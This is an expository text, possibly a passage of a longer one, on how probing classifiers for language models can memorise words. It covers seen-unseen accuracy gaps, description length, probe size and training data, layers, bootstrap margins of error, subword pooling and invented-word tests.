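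Ray Choudhury and Kalra question whether description length is still necessary for probing once researchers remove repeated items from the test set. Voita and Titov had compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers were random. On part-of-speech tagging in OntoNotes, accuracy on the first contextual layer was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively, which made the difference much easier to see. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that ordinary accuracy also separated trained from untrained encoders on most of their filtered datasets.

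Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue on theoretical grounds that description length has no inherent advantage for comparing two encoders when the training set is large. For a simple probe with p weights and n training examples, the description length of the weights is roughly (p/2) log n, whichever vectors the probe uses. However, the total also includes the description length of the labels given the probe, which does depend on the vectors. The probe's description length also varied in Voita and Titov's experiments, where it was several times larger for random tags than for real ones, although they used MLPs and the formula is meant for simpler probes. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their claim to some datasets, particularly large ones, and say that it is not a general criticism of the method.

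Filtering seems to be enough to tell a trained encoder from an untrained one on part-of-speech tagging, but it discards nearly all the common words. Description length keeps those words but does not show how many bits the probe saved by recalling them. A researcher could measure this saving by adding up the bits for seen and unseen tokens separately in each block.

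## Which choices in the probe change the gap?

Two researchers can probe the same model for the same property and find different seen-unseen gaps, because the gap depends on the probe's design, the amount of labelled data and the layer the vectors come from. Its margin of error also depends on whether the researcher treats tokens or word types as the independent units.

### The size and type of the probe

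Rosa, Musil and Mareček found that a more flexible probe can have a larger or smaller gap, depending on the vectors. With contextual vectors, the MLP probe had a larger gap than the linear probe at every training size, as we might expect, since a more flexible probe can memorise more. With static vectors, the MLP had the smaller gap at every size because it was more accurate on unseen words. This is probably because static vectors separate the parts of speech along boundaries that a linear probe cannot draw.

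The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang cut their MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10, which lowered its accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6% and on real tags by only 0.1 points. The linear probe scored lower on random tags than this small MLP, at 71.2%, even though it had about four times as many weights.

Shapiro and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced their multilingual linear probe with an MLP of 16 hidden units, which cut the weights from about 55,000 to 13,000. In all six languages, the MLP did worse on the real labels and better on the random ones. In Spanish, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.91 on real labels, while on random labels it rose from 0.43 to 0.56 (calculated from the published selectivity). The hidden layer's ability to draw non-linear boundaries seems to matter more for memorising than the number of weights.

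With 128 hidden units, the MLP nearly matched the single-language probes on real labels, but its selectivity remained low. Shapiro and colleagues attribute the improvement to memorisation, but it could also come from better generalisation, since a single linear probe may be too simple for six languages at once. Scores on unseen words would help decide between these explanations.

Researchers often try to limit memorisation with regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, the most popular method, did not reduce memorisation in MLP probes for part-of-speech tagging. When dropout randomly blanked out 40% of the values, accuracy on random tags rose from 92.8% to 93.4%. Stopping training early also had little effect. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised selectivity, but only at certain strengths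 that were hard to predict.

One reason may be that researchers usually tune regularisation to improve accuracy on held-out sentences. Most words in those sentences also occur in the probe's training data, so memorising their labels improves accuracy and the tuning does not discourage it. Researchers could instead tune regularisation on words that are absent from the training data.

### The amount of training data

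*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) showed how much the amount of labelled data can change a probing result. Zhang and Bowman studied LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, each trained on one of four tasks: translating English into German, predicting the next word, predicting a neighbouring sentence, or reproducing the input. They also included LSTMs with random weights.

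Their MLP probes predicted 45 parts of speech and 1,327 supertags. A supertag describes how a word combines with the words around it, so a verb that takes an object has a different supertag from one that does not. They trained the probes on all the labelled sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1% (about 400 sentences). Their baseline was a word list that gives each word its most common tag in the training data and treats all words outside the networks' vocabulary as one unknown word.

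The best trained model was a pair of language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. This table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the version trained on 63 million sentences and the better of two untrained networks, both on the first layer above the word vectors.

| Labels used | Part of speech, word list | Part of speech, untrained | Part of speech, trained | Supertags, word list | Supertags, untrained | Supertags, trained |
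|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, the untrained network was about 3 points behind the trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the labels, accuracy on parts of speech fell 2 points for the trained network and 19 for the untrained one. With so few labels, the untrained network did worse than the word list, clearly on parts of speech and by a fraction of a point on supertags.

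But with all the labels, the untrained network beat the word list, so its probe must have used more than the identity of the word being tagged. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe memorised combinations of words. A recurrent network mixes each word with its neighbours even if its weights are random, so the probe could learn that "walk" is a verb after "to" and a noun after "a". Each combination is rarer than the words in it, which would explain why the untrained network needed so many labels to beat the word list.

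To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a vector, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained one. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore cannot come from making neighbouring words easier to identify. Probes on trained vectors may still have memorised some words or combinations, but this would not explain why they beat probes on untrained vectors at tagging.

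The effect of the amount of probe training data is easier to see in the static word vectors at the input of the networks, because they contain no information about neighbouring words. With all the labels, a probe scored 90.2% on random vectors and 90.6% on the best language model's vectors. Both scores are close to the word list's 89.9%, so training the language model appears to add almost nothing. With 1% of the labels, the scores were 79.5% and 89.7%. Many test words do not occur in those 400 training sentences, and only the trained vectors help a probe tag them. With plenty of labels, the probe could memorise most words from either kind of vector, which hid the difference.

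### Does more data mean more memorising?

Other results seem to link more training data with more memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes trained on fewer sentences were more selective. Shapiro and colleagues found that the two languages with the most training tokens, Spanish and Afrikaans, had the lowest selectivity (0.38 and 0.34 at their best layers) and the largest raw gaps between seen and unseen words. But Rosa, Musil and Mareček found that the gap between comparable groups of seen and unseen words shrank as training data grew, for both probes and both kinds of vector.

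These results can all be right, because selectivity, the raw gap and the gap between comparable groups respond to more data in different ways.

Selectivity falls with more training data because the random-label task becomes easier. Additional sentences contain more of the test words and give the probe more examples of each word. Suppose coverage rises from 75% to 97% and chance accuracy is 12%. The ceiling on control accuracy then rises from 75 + 25 × 0.12 = 78% to 97 + 3 × 0.12 ≈ 97.4%. Accuracy on the real task has much less room to rise. Zhang and Bowman's best model reached 94.8% on parts of speech with 1% of the labels and 96.7% with all of them. Selectivity would therefore fall even if the probe memorised the same share of seen words as before. Hewitt and Liang measured the overall effect of training size, but the share due to coverage is an inference.

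The evidence from Shapiro and colleagues is weaker because they compared different languages. Apart from Spanish and Afrikaans, the languages they used for the multilingual probe all had selectivities between 0.46 and 0.50, with no clear trend by training size. Their advice to match the number of training tokens between languages, not just sentences, is still sensible.

More training data can widen the raw gap by leaving only rarer and harder words unseen, as may have happened in Spanish. This explanation is also an inference, and testing it would require varying the amount of training data within one language.

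Rosa, Musil and Mareček's procedure avoids that problem by making the two groups comparable. It also excludes nearly all common words, so most of the seen words that are scored occur in only one or two training sentences, whether the probe is trained on 50 sentences or 30,000. A larger training set mainly increases the number of other words the probe has to fit.

Fifty sentences contain only a few hundred different words, and a linear probe may be able to store a label for nearly all of them. With 30,000 sentences, it has to fit tens of thousands of words with the same number of weights. Learning a feature shared by many nouns then reduces the probe's errors far more than storing a label for one rare noun. The larger sample also gives the probe more examples to learn that feature from.

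The results with static vectors fit the explanation that the linear probe ran out of capacity to memorise and the MLP did not. As the training data grew, the linear probe's gap narrowed by 18.7 points, about 5 from lower accuracy on seen words and almost 14 from higher accuracy on unseen ones. The MLP's gap narrowed because it became much better on unseen words, while its accuracy on seen words barely changed. These results don't prove the explanation, because the scored words also became rarer as the data grew.

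More data seems to give a probe more chance to memorise common words but to reduce how much it gains from memorising rare ones. Selectivity mostly reflects the common words, because they make up most test tokens, whereas the gap between comparable groups, as Rosa, Musil and Mareček measure it, reflects only the uncommon ones.

A better experiment would score the same words at every training size. A researcher could divide the vocabulary once, as Bisazza and Tump did, and fix the number of labelled examples for each scored seen word. Adding labelled examples of other words would then show whether having more words to fit reduces memorising. Adding examples of the scored words instead would show the effect of repetition.

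### The layer

Li and Subramani trained linear probes and MLP probes with 64 hidden units to predict a word's lexeme (its dictionary form) and its inflection at each layer of 25 language models, including BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They used treebanks in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

In English, the linear probes identified the lexeme correctly for 80% to 100% of words in the early layers, but accuracy declined with depth. The decline was steepest in encoder-only models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a position. Averaged over models, accuracy in Turkish fell from 95% to 25%, while in Russian and Chinese it was still 60% to 80% in the later layers. Inflection remained much easier to identify, with accuracy of about 90% to 100% at every layer in English and 80% to 90% in Turkish.

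If a probe for inflection relies partly on word identity, its seen-unseen gap should shrink in the later layers. Shapiro and colleagues' results are consistent with this: in most of their languages, selectivity was highest at layer 8 or 10 of multilingual BERT. But accuracy on the real labels was highest at layer 6, so the most accurate layer was often not the one where memorising was hardest.

Li and Subramani caution that part of the difference between lexemes and inflections could arise because lexemes are harder to predict. They also found that linear probes were generally more selective than MLPs at all depths. For lexemes, MLPs were slightly more accurate than linear probes but less selective, which Li and Subramani interpret as a sign of memorising.

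The choice of vector within a layer matters too. Most probes read the residual stream, the running vector to which each part of a layer adds its output. When Li and Subramani probed the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from other words, lexeme accuracy in the middle layers was about 20% to 40%, compared with 60% to 90% in the residual stream. Inflection was also harder to read from the attention outputs, but the difference was smaller.

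The amount of pretraining also has an effect. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, lexeme accuracy was highest early in pretraining and then tended to decline, while inflection was already easy to decode at the earliest checkpoints. A probe on a partly trained model may therefore have more opportunity to memorise words than one on the finished model.

In a follow-up, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the exact input token at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the output. Li and Subramani mostly report averages over groups of models, which could smooth out such a dip. They also probed for dictionary forms, which different forms of a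 word share, rather than exact tokens.

Word choice can still affect the vectors in layers where a linear probe has trouble naming the word. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences with paraphrases and with sentences that used nearly the same words but had a different meaning. The models most often placed a sentence closer to the one with similar words in roughly the same middle layers where tokens were hardest to identify. The dip therefore doesn't establish that the middle layers are the best place to avoid memorising, and a researcher should measure the gap at each layer rather than infer it from how easily a probe can name the word.

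Differences between layers can also come from the network's design. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, part-of-speech accuracy was about 94% on the first layer and 90% on the second. Researchers can measure how much of a difference between layers exists before training by comparing the same layers in a trained and an untrained encoder.

### The margin of error

Once the probe, data and layer are fixed, the researcher still has to decide whether a gap of a few points could be due to chance. The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p measured on N tokens is:

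standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

This assumes that each token is an independent test of the probe, but tokens of the same word are not. If the probe mistakes "saunter" for a noun in one sentence, it will probably do so in others. With static vectors, it must give every token of "saunter" the same label, so ten tokens of a word that always has the same part of speech provide no more information about the probe than one.

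If each word occurs m times in the test set, the standard error is approximately:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the probe's successes on two tokens of the same word. It is 0 if success on one token doesn't help predict success on the other, and 1 if the probe gets either all or none of each word's tokens right. Contextual vectors should lower ρ, because each token has its own vector, but they are unlikely to reduce it to 0.

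Suppose a probe is right for about 90% of tokens in both the seen and unseen groups, and each group has 1,000 tokens, from 100 words that occur ten times each. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.95 points for each group and a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points for the gap, so a gap of 3 points would look statistically significant. But if ρ, the correlation between the probe's results on tokens of the same word, is 0.5, the standard error for each group is 2.2 points and the margin for the gap is about 6.2 points. The same gap could then easily be due to chance.

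In real text, some words occur far more often than others, and the researcher does not know ρ in advance. Resampling by word type, a form of the statistical method known as the bootstrap, deals with both problems:

1. For each word type in the seen and unseen groups, record how many test tokens it has and how many the probe classified correctly.
2. From each group, draw as many types as the group contains, at random and with replacement, so that some types appear more than once and others not at all.
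3. Include all tokens of each drawn type, and count them again each time the type is drawn.
4. Calculate the accuracy of each group and the gap between them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

For F1, the researcher records correct, wrong and missed labels for each type and adds them up in the same way.

Computing the confidence interval by resampling word types instead of tokens can change the conclusion when a few words dominate a group. Suppose an unseen group contains 50 tokens. One company name accounts for 30 of them, and the probe gets it wrong every time. Another 20 words occur once each, and the probe gets 18 of them right. Accuracy is 18/50 = 36%, and the usual formula, which treats tokens as independent, gives a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 49%. When we resample the 21 types, the name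 is missing from about 36% of the samples, and accuracy in those samples averages 90%. The true accuracy on unseen words could therefore be far outside the usual interval. This is a realistic problem in news text, because an article about an unfamiliar company will repeat its name.

The choice between resampling tokens and resampling types matters little if few test words repeat. The test sets of Ács, Hamerlik and colleagues have about 190 different target words among 200 tokens, so the two methods would give similar intervals.

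The right unit for resampling depends on what the probe could memorise. The random splits in *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* keep each phrase on one side of the split but can put phrases with the same verb on both sides. The study's main split avoids this, and random splits could too if all phrases with the same verb were drawn together. If a probe can recognise "hradem" because it trained on "hradu", the researcher should resample dictionary forms instead of word forms.

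Resampling the test words does not measure how much the result would change with different training sentences. Rosa, Musil and Mareček's ten repetitions vary the training sentences but always use the same test sentences. A researcher can combine the two methods by training probes on several random divisions, pooling the results and then resampling word types. Many words will be seen in some divisions and unseen in others, so each draw of a word should include its results from both groups. A hard word then lowers accuracy in both groups, and much of its effect cancels out in the gap.

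## When is an unseen word really new?

A probe may classify "sauntered" correctly even if its training data has no label for that word. The data may include hundreds of other words that end in "ed", or other forms of the same lemma (dictionary form), such as "saunter" and "saunters". The language model has also probably processed "sauntered" many times in pretraining, so the word's vector may already resemble those of other verbs. All three factors can raise accuracy on unseen words, and the seen-unseen gap does not separate their effects.

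### What a suffix gives away

Suppose a tokenizer cuts "sauntered" into "saunter" and "ed", and the researcher gives the probe the vector of the last piece. At the input layer, before the model has used any context, "ed" has nearly the same vector in "sauntered" as in "painted" and "jumped". If almost all the training words ending in that piece were past-tense verbs, the probe can label "sauntered" correctly without any information about "saunter".

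When a probe labels an unseen word using a unit that also appears in training words, it is strictly speaking generalising. But it is also recalling the label of a familiar unit, as it would recall the label of a memorised word. Ács, Hamerlik and colleagues' results with untrained encoders suggest that this can work even with random vectors.

Whether a probe that stores a label for "ed" is memorising depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The result supports the claim that the vectors contain information about word endings, but it is no evidence that pretraining taught the model to group past-tense verbs together. English marks the past tense with "ed", so a person who uses the ending to interpret a new verb knows some morphology.

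Some words can help distinguish a stored ending from a more general representation of the past tense. "Sacred" and "hundred" end in "ed" but are not verbs, while "slept" and "sang" are past-tense verbs without that ending. A probe that only stored a label for "ed" would have no basis for labelling an unseen "slept", and it would mislabel "sacred" if the tokenizer split off the last two letters. Irregular verbs are mostly common, so the researcher would have to keep them out of the training data.

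Tokenizers do not always split words into meaningful parts. In an example from *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), byte-pair encoding, which builds pieces from frequent letter sequences, splits "shooting" into "sho" and "oting". Morfessor, a tool designed to find meaningful parts, splits it into "shoot" and "ing". A probe that has stored a label for "ing" can use it only with the Morfessor split.

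### Spelling and unseen words in Arabic

*What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017) compared translation systems with and without access to spelling. The word-based systems learned a separate vector for each word, while the character-based systems computed each word's vector from its letters, so the vectors of words with the same ending shared some information from the start. Both types of system then used a recurrent encoder to process the whole sentence. The researchers froze the systems and trained MLP probes on the encoders' vectors.

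For Arabic words in an Arabic–Hebrew system, part-of-speech accuracy was 78.2% with the word-based encoder and 92.5% with the character-based one, a gain of 14.3 points. On unseen words, the gain was 37.6 points. For full morphological tags, which also cover features such as gender and number, the gains were 14.5 points overall and 32.7 on unseen words. The character-based encoder helped less with words that occurred more often in training.

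The errors show that prefixes and endings mattered. Arabic writes "the" as a prefix, "Al-", and probes on the word-based encoder often tagged nouns with this prefix as nouns without it. Probes on the character-based encoder hardly ever made this mistake. They were also much better at tagging plural nouns, which usually have endings such as "-wn" or "-At", but only slightly better at tagging conjunctions and determiners.

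These figures also show how much spelling can change the seen-unseen gap. Unseen words gained 37.6 points and all words together gained 14.3, so seen words must have gained less than 14.3. The gap therefore narrowed by more than 23 points, although the probe design and test words stayed the same. A small gap can mean that an encoder has access to spelling rather than that it has learned a more abstract idea of "noun".

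Belinkov and colleagues do not specify whether "unseen" words were missing from the probe's training data or the translation system's. Some of the 37.6 points may come from words that the word-based system replaced with an "unknown" symbol, which would leave the probe with only the context. The 14.3-point gain was on a hand-tagged treebank separate from the translation data. When the researchers trained and tested the probes on automatically tagged translation data, the gain was only 6.3 points. The treebank could have produced a larger gain because it contained more words unknown to the translation system, but the automatically tagged training set was also five times as large.

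### Separating words, lemmas or pieces

Splitting the data by word form, lemma or subword removes some kinds of overlap between the training and test sets but leaves others. In this table, we assume that the tokenizer splits off regular endings.

| What the split keeps apart | Example in training | Possible test word | What they can still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | "walked" | "walks" | The lemma and its pieces |
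| Lemmas | "walked" | "sauntered" | The ending |
| Last pieces | "walked" | "walks" | The lemma and its first piece |
| All pieces | "walked" | "sang" | No spelled piece |

The best way to split the words depends on the label. A noun's gender usually belongs to the lemma, so every form of the Czech noun "hrad" is masculine. A probe that recognises the lemma can therefore recall the gender of a form it has never seen, and only a lemma split prevents this. Tense varies between forms of the same lemma, so knowing that a word is a form of "saunter" does not reveal its tense. The ending often does, and a lemma split does not remove that cue.

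Li and Subramani's results show why the split matters for inflection. At the input layer of Llama 3 8B, their linear probe scored 91.2% on English inflection. Its selectivity was 4.1 points, so it scored 87.1% when word forms were given random labels. The probe could score that high only by memorising forms, so most of the test words, probably more than four-fifths, must have appeared in the probe's training data in exactly the same form.

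A quarter of the way up the model, the probe's accuracy was 97.1% on the real labels and about 45.5% on the random ones. This makes it much less likely that the probe achieved its score at that layer by recalling whole words. But it could still have relied on endings. The control task gives "walked" and "painted" unrelated labels, so a stored label for "ed" helps with the real task but not with the control, and high selectivity is therefore no evidence against this kind of memorising.

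It is less clear how much familiarity with a lemma helps. *The SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task on Unsupervised Morphological Paradigm Completion* (2020) compared systems that generate all the forms of a given lemma, such as "walks" and "walked" from "walk". One system scored 7.85 points lower on lemmas missing from its text corpus, while the baseline did equally well on seen and unseen lemmas. The organisers found little evidence that unseen lemmas were harder. These systems produced words and were not probes, so their results are only a rough guide.

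Keeping every piece out of either training or test means discarding many words. If each piece has a 1/2 chance of being assigned to training, a word with three different pieces has a 1/8 chance of falling entirely in training and a 1/8 chance of falling entirely in test, so the researcher has to discard three-quarters of such words. Splitting by last piece discards none, but holding out "ed" removes many regular past-tense verbs from training, so the result may depend heavily on which endings the researcher holds out. A simpler option is to keep an ordinary split and report accuracy separately for unseen words whose last piece occurred in training with the same label and those whose last piece did not.

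Another option is to compare the probe with a network that has no pretraining, such as the letter-by-letter baseline of Ács, Hamerlik and colleagues. For verb number (singular or plural), the baseline scored 95.1% and probes on multilingual BERT scored 95.8%. For verb tense, the scores were 90.7% and 91.7%. On both tasks, success on new words is weak evidence about what pretraining contributed, because a small network could learn nearly as much from 2,000 sentences. For noun case, the scores were 78.9% and 88.8%, so pretraining seems to have added something that the spelling in those sentences did not supply. The network also processes the rest of the sentence, so it does not isolate the effect of word endings.

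### Which piece reaches the probe

Pooling means getting a single vector for a word that the tokenizer has split. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared nine pooling methods on two multilingual models. This table gives the accuracy of MLP probes on the sixth layer of multilingual BERT.

| Task | First piece | Last piece |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish, case of nouns | 33.0% | 90.7% |
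| Czech, gender of adjectives | 41.5% | 77.1% |
| English, form of verbs | 83.7% | 91.2% |
| Finnish, part of speech | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| English, part of speech | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Korean, part of speech | 84.8% | 93.6% |

In the first three tasks, no target word occurred in both training and test, so these accuracies are all for unseen words. Changing which piece of a word the probe read raised accuracy on Finnish case by almost 58 points, with the language model unchanged. Finnish marks case at the end of the noun, and multilingual BERT's tokenizer splits 67% of Finnish words, compared with 14% of English ones. Part-of-speech accuracy usually changed much less, with Korean as the main exception.

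The model passes some information about the ending to the first piece. The gap between the first and last pieces was largest in the lower layers, where the last piece was up to eight times as accurate on Finnish case, and it narrowed in the higher layers. On Arabic noun case, the first piece did better than the last, scoring 76.5% against 73.3%. The researchers suggest this is because modern Arabic often drops the case ending and the first piece is closer to a preceding preposition, which can indicate the case.

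Pooling could therefore change the seen-unseen gap. The first piece of a long word often helps to identify the word, which makes memorising easier, while the last piece is often an ending that many words share. We expect a smaller gap with the last piece when the label depends on the ending. Ács, Kádár and Kornai did not measure the gap, but their advice to try at least three pooling methods seems just as useful for measuring it.

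### Words the model has never met

Invented words remove the third kind of familiarity, exposure in pretraining. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) started with English-like nonsense words and added regular endings by rule, which gave 1,361 word types. They then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with nonsense words of the same grammatical kind, wherever they had one. For example, a plural noun became a nonsense plural. Words like "the" stayed as they were. They named the method after "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

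They had trained their probes on ordinary sentences to recover the grammatical tree, meaning which words link directly to which. They used two kinds of probe on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The first kind predicts the tree itself, and its share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. BERT still beat the best baseline, static word vectors with position information, by 20.4 points.

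The second probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words, and its score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only typical tree shapes fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 scored by a baseline that links each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes relied partly on meaning. For example, a probe can predict that "dog" and "barked" belong together without analysing the grammar. They draw no conclusion about how much syntax the models encode, because the weakness could lie in the probes. To test the models fairly, they would have had to train the probes on nonsense sentences too, but they had too few nonsense words for that.

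Other changes could also have contributed to the drop. In training, the probes had seen most of the words in the original sentences but none of the nonsense words. The tokenizers probably split nonsense words more often as well, and the researchers used the first piece of a split word, which usually leaves out the ending. A third set of sentences, with the same words replaced by random real words absent from the probes' training data, would help to separate these effects. These sentences would be as meaningless as the nonsense ones, so any difference in accuracy between the two sets would come mainly from pretraining exposure and tokenization.

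Nonsense words with regular endings still have familiar spellings. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, removed this spelling cue too. BERT's vocabulary includes 1,000 unused tokens whose random vectors pretraining never changed. They picked two of these as new words and gave BERT one sentence for each, such as "A ___ needs two people" for a noun and "She ___ at the group" for a verb. They trained only the two new vectors and froze the rest of the model. They then gave BERT new sentences with a gap and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct new word, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

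Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, found that during training the new vectors moved towards those of known words in the same category. They then skipped the training and placed 20 new tokens per category at random points within the region occupied by known nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They drew the regions in two dimensions and converted the points back into full BERT vectors.

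| Pair of categories | Trained on one sentence per word (Kim and Smolensky) | Placed near known words (Misra and Kim) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1% | 81% |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1% | 80% |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3% | 89% |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3% | 70% |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7% | 87% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2% | 93% |

BERT scored above chance on every pair in both experiments, so it can use a word appropriately even when the word has no familiar spelling and did not appear in pretraining. But BERT took an average of 51 passes over the two sentences to reach Kim and Smolensky's results, whereas people can often infer a word's category from a single exposure.

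Kim and Smolensky also warn that success does not prove that BERT has a general category. A new vector might work because it is close to one particular noun. They proposed checking whether a whole region of vectors works, and Misra and Kim's results suggest that it does. But Misra and Kim do not see this as evidence against learning from stored examples, because they argue that behaviour that looks abstract can come from a compressed record of a model's training examples.

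Neither experiment trained a probe, so a probe memorising words cannot explain the results, but the results also do not show whether a particular probe generalises. A researcher could test this by training a part-of-speech probe on ordinary words and then applying it to sentences that contain the new tokens. The researcher would first need to check that the model treats each token as intended. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) does this for invented verbs by comparing sentences that call for a verb with sentences that do not, and keeping the version of the new vector that best separates them.

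### Rare words in large language models

Most of a probe's unseen words are real but uncommon. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, tested how replacing common words with rarer ones affects large language models. They measured only task performance and trained no probes.

Researchers replaced nouns and verbs in eight English tests with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The synonyms were generally less frequent in the models' pretraining data. For OLMo 7B, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 64.6% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and from 85% to 65% on COPA, which tests knowledge of causes and effects. Accuracy also fell on tests of grammar, from 89.7% to 76.0% for subject–verb agreement and from 94.7% to 83.1% for agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books").

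Frequency may not explain the whole drop, because a synonym can be awkward in its new sentence. Another language model classified about 95% of a sample of altered sentences as keeping their meaning, but those sentences could still sound odd. The researchers also compared unaltered test items by how often their seven-token sequences occurred in the pretraining data. The models scored higher on items with more common sequences, by up to 20 points on PIQA but only slightly on the grammar tests.

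Poorer vectors for rare words would widen the gap between a probe's accuracy on seen and unseen words, even if the probe memorised nothing. Researchers can check for this when a model's pretraining data is public. Ruzzetti and colleagues used searchable indexes of OLMo's and Pythia's pretraining data to count word sequences. Researchers could use the same indexes to count how often each word in a probe's dataset occurred in pretraining, then compare seen and unseen words that occurred equally often.

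## Does success on unseen words show that the probe reads context?

A probe that labels an unseen word correctly can't have recalled that word's label from its training data, but it may not have used context either. Rosa, Musil and Mareček's MLP probe tagged up to 94.2% of unseen tokens correctly from static embeddings, which contain no information about the sentence a word appears in. Pretraining had already given different nouns similar vectors, so the probe could tag an unseen noun by its similarity to nouns in the training data.

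A probe can also classify unseen words correctly by using other shortcuts. It can predict the class that most unfamiliar words belong to. It can also use a word's vector to identify a familiar neighbour, such as "the" in "the gazebo", and predict a noun because nouns often follow "the". This second shortcut works equally well on seen and unseen words, so a probe that relied on it could show no gap in accuracy between them.

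### Guessing the commonest class

The fair baseline for accuracy on unseen words is the score from always guessing the most common class among those words. Suppose nouns make up 25% of all test tokens but 60 of the 100 unseen tokens. A probe that labels every unseen word a noun gets 60% of the unseen tokens right. That is well above the 25% scored by calling every test token a noun, but it is no better than the baseline for unseen words.

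A probe may be able to detect that a word is rare, even though it has no list of its training words. BERT's vectors for rare and frequent words differ, so if most rare words in the training data are nouns, the probe can learn to label any word with a vector typical of rare words as a noun.

Scores for each class reveal this kind of guessing. In the example, the probe gets all 60 nouns right and the other 40 words wrong. Macro F1, the unweighted mean of the classes' F1 scores, also reveals it. F1 for nouns is 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 40) = 0.75. If the other 40 words are verbs, adjectives and adverbs, F1 is zero for those three classes, and macro F1 is 0.75 / 4 ≈ 0.19.

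### What a vector reveals about neighbouring words

In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) measured how well a probe can predict the words around a token from that token's vector alone. They applied Zhang and Bowman's test to BERT and ELMo, using sentences from the English Web Treebank. They trained separate MLP probes for the word itself and for each position up to three words before or after it. Each probe had 64 hidden units, was trained on 43,124 examples, and chose among 8,282 words.

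| Word to name | BERT, best layer | ELMo, static word vectors | ELMo, first contextual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8% | 85.0% | 81.5% |
| Next word | 62.3% | 12.1% | 43.7% |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 11.3% | 43.9% |
| Two words away | 24.2% | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| Three words away | 14.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% |

The static vectors show how often a probe can guess a neighbour from the word itself. With BERT's third layer, a probe identifies the next word about five times as often. Even the 62.3% understates the useful information, because a probe that misses the exact word may still recover a similar one, such as another form of the same verb.

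Kunz and Kuhlmann then propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns its task using only the identity of the neighbouring words. They treat it as a null hypothesis, which they have not shown to be true but which a study should be able to reject before concluding that the vectors encode linguistic structure.

They argue that the usual baselines cannot reject this hypothesis. Random word vectors and random labels only measure how well a probe can memorise. Static embeddings contain no explicit information about neighbouring words, so the hypothesis predicts that contextual vectors will outperform static ones. An untrained encoder is a stronger baseline because it mixes in neighbouring words. But trained vectors could still outperform untrained ones by storing the neighbours in a more usable form, or by storing different neighbours.

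Some evidence already counts against the hypothesis. Neighbouring words were easier to identify from Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks than from their trained ones, yet the untrained networks were worse for tagging. However, the test of neighbouring words covered only words of medium frequency, which excludes "the" and other words that help most with tagging. A probe trained on Hebrew also worked to some extent on Arabic, where the neighbouring words were all new to it. The hypothesis could explain that result only if equivalent words in the two languages leave similar traces in multilingual BERT's embeddings.

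### Do very simple probes settle it?

Researchers often argue that a very simple probe, or one with very little training data, can succeed only if the vectors already contain the structure. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested this argument on two tasks: naming the grammatical link between two words, and deciding whether one word is the grammatical head of the other. They compared BERT's input layer with its sixth layer, which works best for these tasks. They cut the probe from 64 hidden units to 1 and, separately, the training set from 4,096 examples to 64.

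The sixth layer's lead over the input layer nearly vanished when the probe had very few hidden units. The input layer was ahead with up to 1,024 training examples for naming links and up to 512 for finding heads. If the sixth layer held grammar in an easily readable form, its lead should have been largest when the probe was smallest or had the least training data.

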